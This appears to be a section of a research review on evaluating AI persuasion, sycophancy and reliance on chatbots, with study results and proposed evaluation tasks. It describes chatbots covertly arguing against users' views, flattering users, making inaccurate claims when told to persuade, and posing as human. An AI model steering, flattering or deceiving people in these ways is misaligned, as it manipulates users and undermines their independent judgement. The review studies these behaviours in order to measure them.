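People kept at least as large a share of their change in opinion when AI had persuaded them as when humans had. Opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend not to last, so this suggests that AI's many claims did not work by leaving people no time to think of objections.

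People can also discount what an openly persuasive chatbot tells them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against people's economic misconceptions in three rounds of messages, and it was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. Warnings made little difference in the autocomplete experiments, perhaps because it is easier to allow for bias in an argument than in suggestions for one's own sentences. Discounting the chatbot also had a drawback, because these people held on to the misconceptions it argued against.

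### Persuasion that people have not asked for

The participants described so far had all agreed to discuss politics for a study. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a platform, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

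Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 *standard deviations*, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. One open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimated that the covert method shifted opinions on a proposed payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open one by 21.

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never saw one. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it averaged only about 0.06 standard deviations among them (0.034 ÷ 0.6), perhaps because the chatbot raised the idea only in passing and at most once per session.

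A smaller experiment on the same platform had a different result. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable view moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations. Because the slant had a clear effect when people discussed the subject, evaluators should look for slant in answers to political questions before they search conversations about unrelated subjects such as recipes.

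The table shows how much of each effect remained later.

| Experiment | Effect soon afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, Velez and colleagues | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 after three weeks |
| US election, Lin and colleagues | 2 to 3 points | About a third after one month |
| British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | About 9 points for GPT-4o | 36% to 42% after one month |
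| AI against human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |

A small part of one conversation's effect can last for months, but most of it disappears. This matters for both severity and timing, since a campaign that reaches voters the day before an election doesn't need the effect to last.

The small effect of covert steering makes harm less likely but does not make the method acceptable. The right to hold opinions has no exception for ineffective manipulation, and a company that secretly steered millions of users would still fail the test of concealment. Outsiders may struggle to detect the steering from outputs if the chatbot only occasionally mentions the cause it promotes, so inspecting the company's instructions to the model would probably work better than a benchmark.

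Measuring opinions is also a poor way to test a chatbot that poses as a human. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasive effect. A survey might therefore find no difference between a chatbot labelled as AI and one that pretends to be a neighbour. An evaluator should test the deception directly by setting up a forum conversation, having someone ask the chatbot whether it is human, and counting how often it claims to be.

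### Agreement with what the user already thinks

Sycophancy can change how people judge their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured how people felt about a conflict with another person. Those who used a sycophantic model rated themselves 1.08 points more in the right and 0.53 points less likely to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. People with a favourable attitude to AI showed a larger increase in feeling right, so they may be a vulnerable group that evaluators would not find on a standard list.

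These results show that people's opinions changed, with some risk that they return to the source of the problem, but they don't show that people had lost the ability to disagree with the model.

There is also evidence that people discount flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made choices in 30 settings with advice from an AI. The advice was sycophantic, but it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users took useful information from the advice and, on average, corrected for its sycophancy. Advice about a quarrel may be different because the model receives only one side's account, and so has little information to offer beyond its approval.

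An evaluator who compares only a flattering chatbot with one that argues back can't tell whether flattery made people more certain or criticism made them less so. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoids this problem by including a chatbot that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring thought. It asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help, and recorded whether they found it and how confident they were. If feedback that confirmed people's guesses made them more confident but no more likely to find the rule, it would have impaired their thinking in a way that a survey of opinions can't detect. An evaluator could adapt this task to politics by asking people to work out from a set of documents why a hospital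 closed.

### Relying on a model to study or draft

The evidence on reliance on generative AI is the hardest to connect to a right. ODIHR cites reports that critical thinking is declining among people who use generative AI, including professionals. Bhat and colleagues mention a study by Kosmyna and others in which people who wrote with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than those who wrote without one, a result Kosmyna's team called "cognitive debt".

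Weaker brain activity during a task may mean only that the task was easier, as arithmetic is with a calculator. It doesn't show that someone's opinion changed or that they lost control over it. People might lose practice in forming opinions, and the effects of that could take years to appear. An adult who has a model draft a dull report has chosen to save the effort, and it would be odd to call this a violation of her freedom of thought.

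The case is stronger for schoolchildren, who are still learning to reason and may have to use whatever tool their school has bought. ODIHR also sees possible benefits in adaptive lessons and in resources for underserved areas, so the risk depends on what the tool does. A pupil does less of her own thinking when a model writes her first draft on immigration than when it generates questions about a draft she has already written.

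An evaluator could compare these two uses by randomly assigning pupils to one or the other, then asking them a week later, without the model, to defend their essay and give the best argument against it. If those who started from the model's draft did much worse, that would suggest the model had replaced some of their thinking.

### The case for persuasive AI

Accurate arguments can also help people think freely. Someone who believes a false rumour about immigrants is reasoning from bad information, and if a chatbot corrects her, she changes her opinion for a good reason. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI persuasion should be compared with the persuasion people would otherwise encounter, much of which is selective or misleading. They add that cheap AI advocacy could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

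The experiments give this view some support. In the 2025 study, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate when fact-checked. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, so a chatbot can change people's minds without lying.

The methods that made models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate. This trade-off may not hold for every model, since Chen and colleagues found that the same kind of instruction made GPT models less persuasive. Still, a developer who trains a model only to persuade has little reason to expect it to inform people well.

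AI can also help people discuss politics without pushing them towards a position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Their policy positions did not change.

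Counting every change of opinion as harm would penalise a chatbot for correcting a rumour. An evaluator would do better to record whether the chatbot's claims were accurate, whether it disclosed which side it was arguing for, and whether people could explain the opposing case afterwards.

### Which tasks to select

Suggesting text while someone writes about a disputed subject is the strongest candidate for evaluation among the tasks that could affect how people form opinions. In experiments, slanted suggestions changed people's opinions, most people did not notice the slant, and warnings did not protect them. An evaluator could begin with school essays and letters to politicians, because people are often still deciding what they think when they write them.

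Answering direct questions about disputed policies is also a good task to test. People raise these subjects themselves, so a slanted answer could influence their opinions. The test should use ordinary requests for an explanation, because a model that argues well when told to persuade may give balanced answers otherwise. Openly partisan campaign chatbots are also worth testing, but mainly for the accuracy of their claims, which concerns access to information.

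The best-supported task for studying flattery is advice about a personal conflict, especially on companion services that attract young or lonely people. Evidence that flattery makes political opinions more extreme is less consistent, so an evaluator should run a small pilot before building a benchmark around it. Schoolwork drafting also needs a pilot first, because pupils' vulnerability justifies a study but existing evidence doesn't yet show which uses are harmful.
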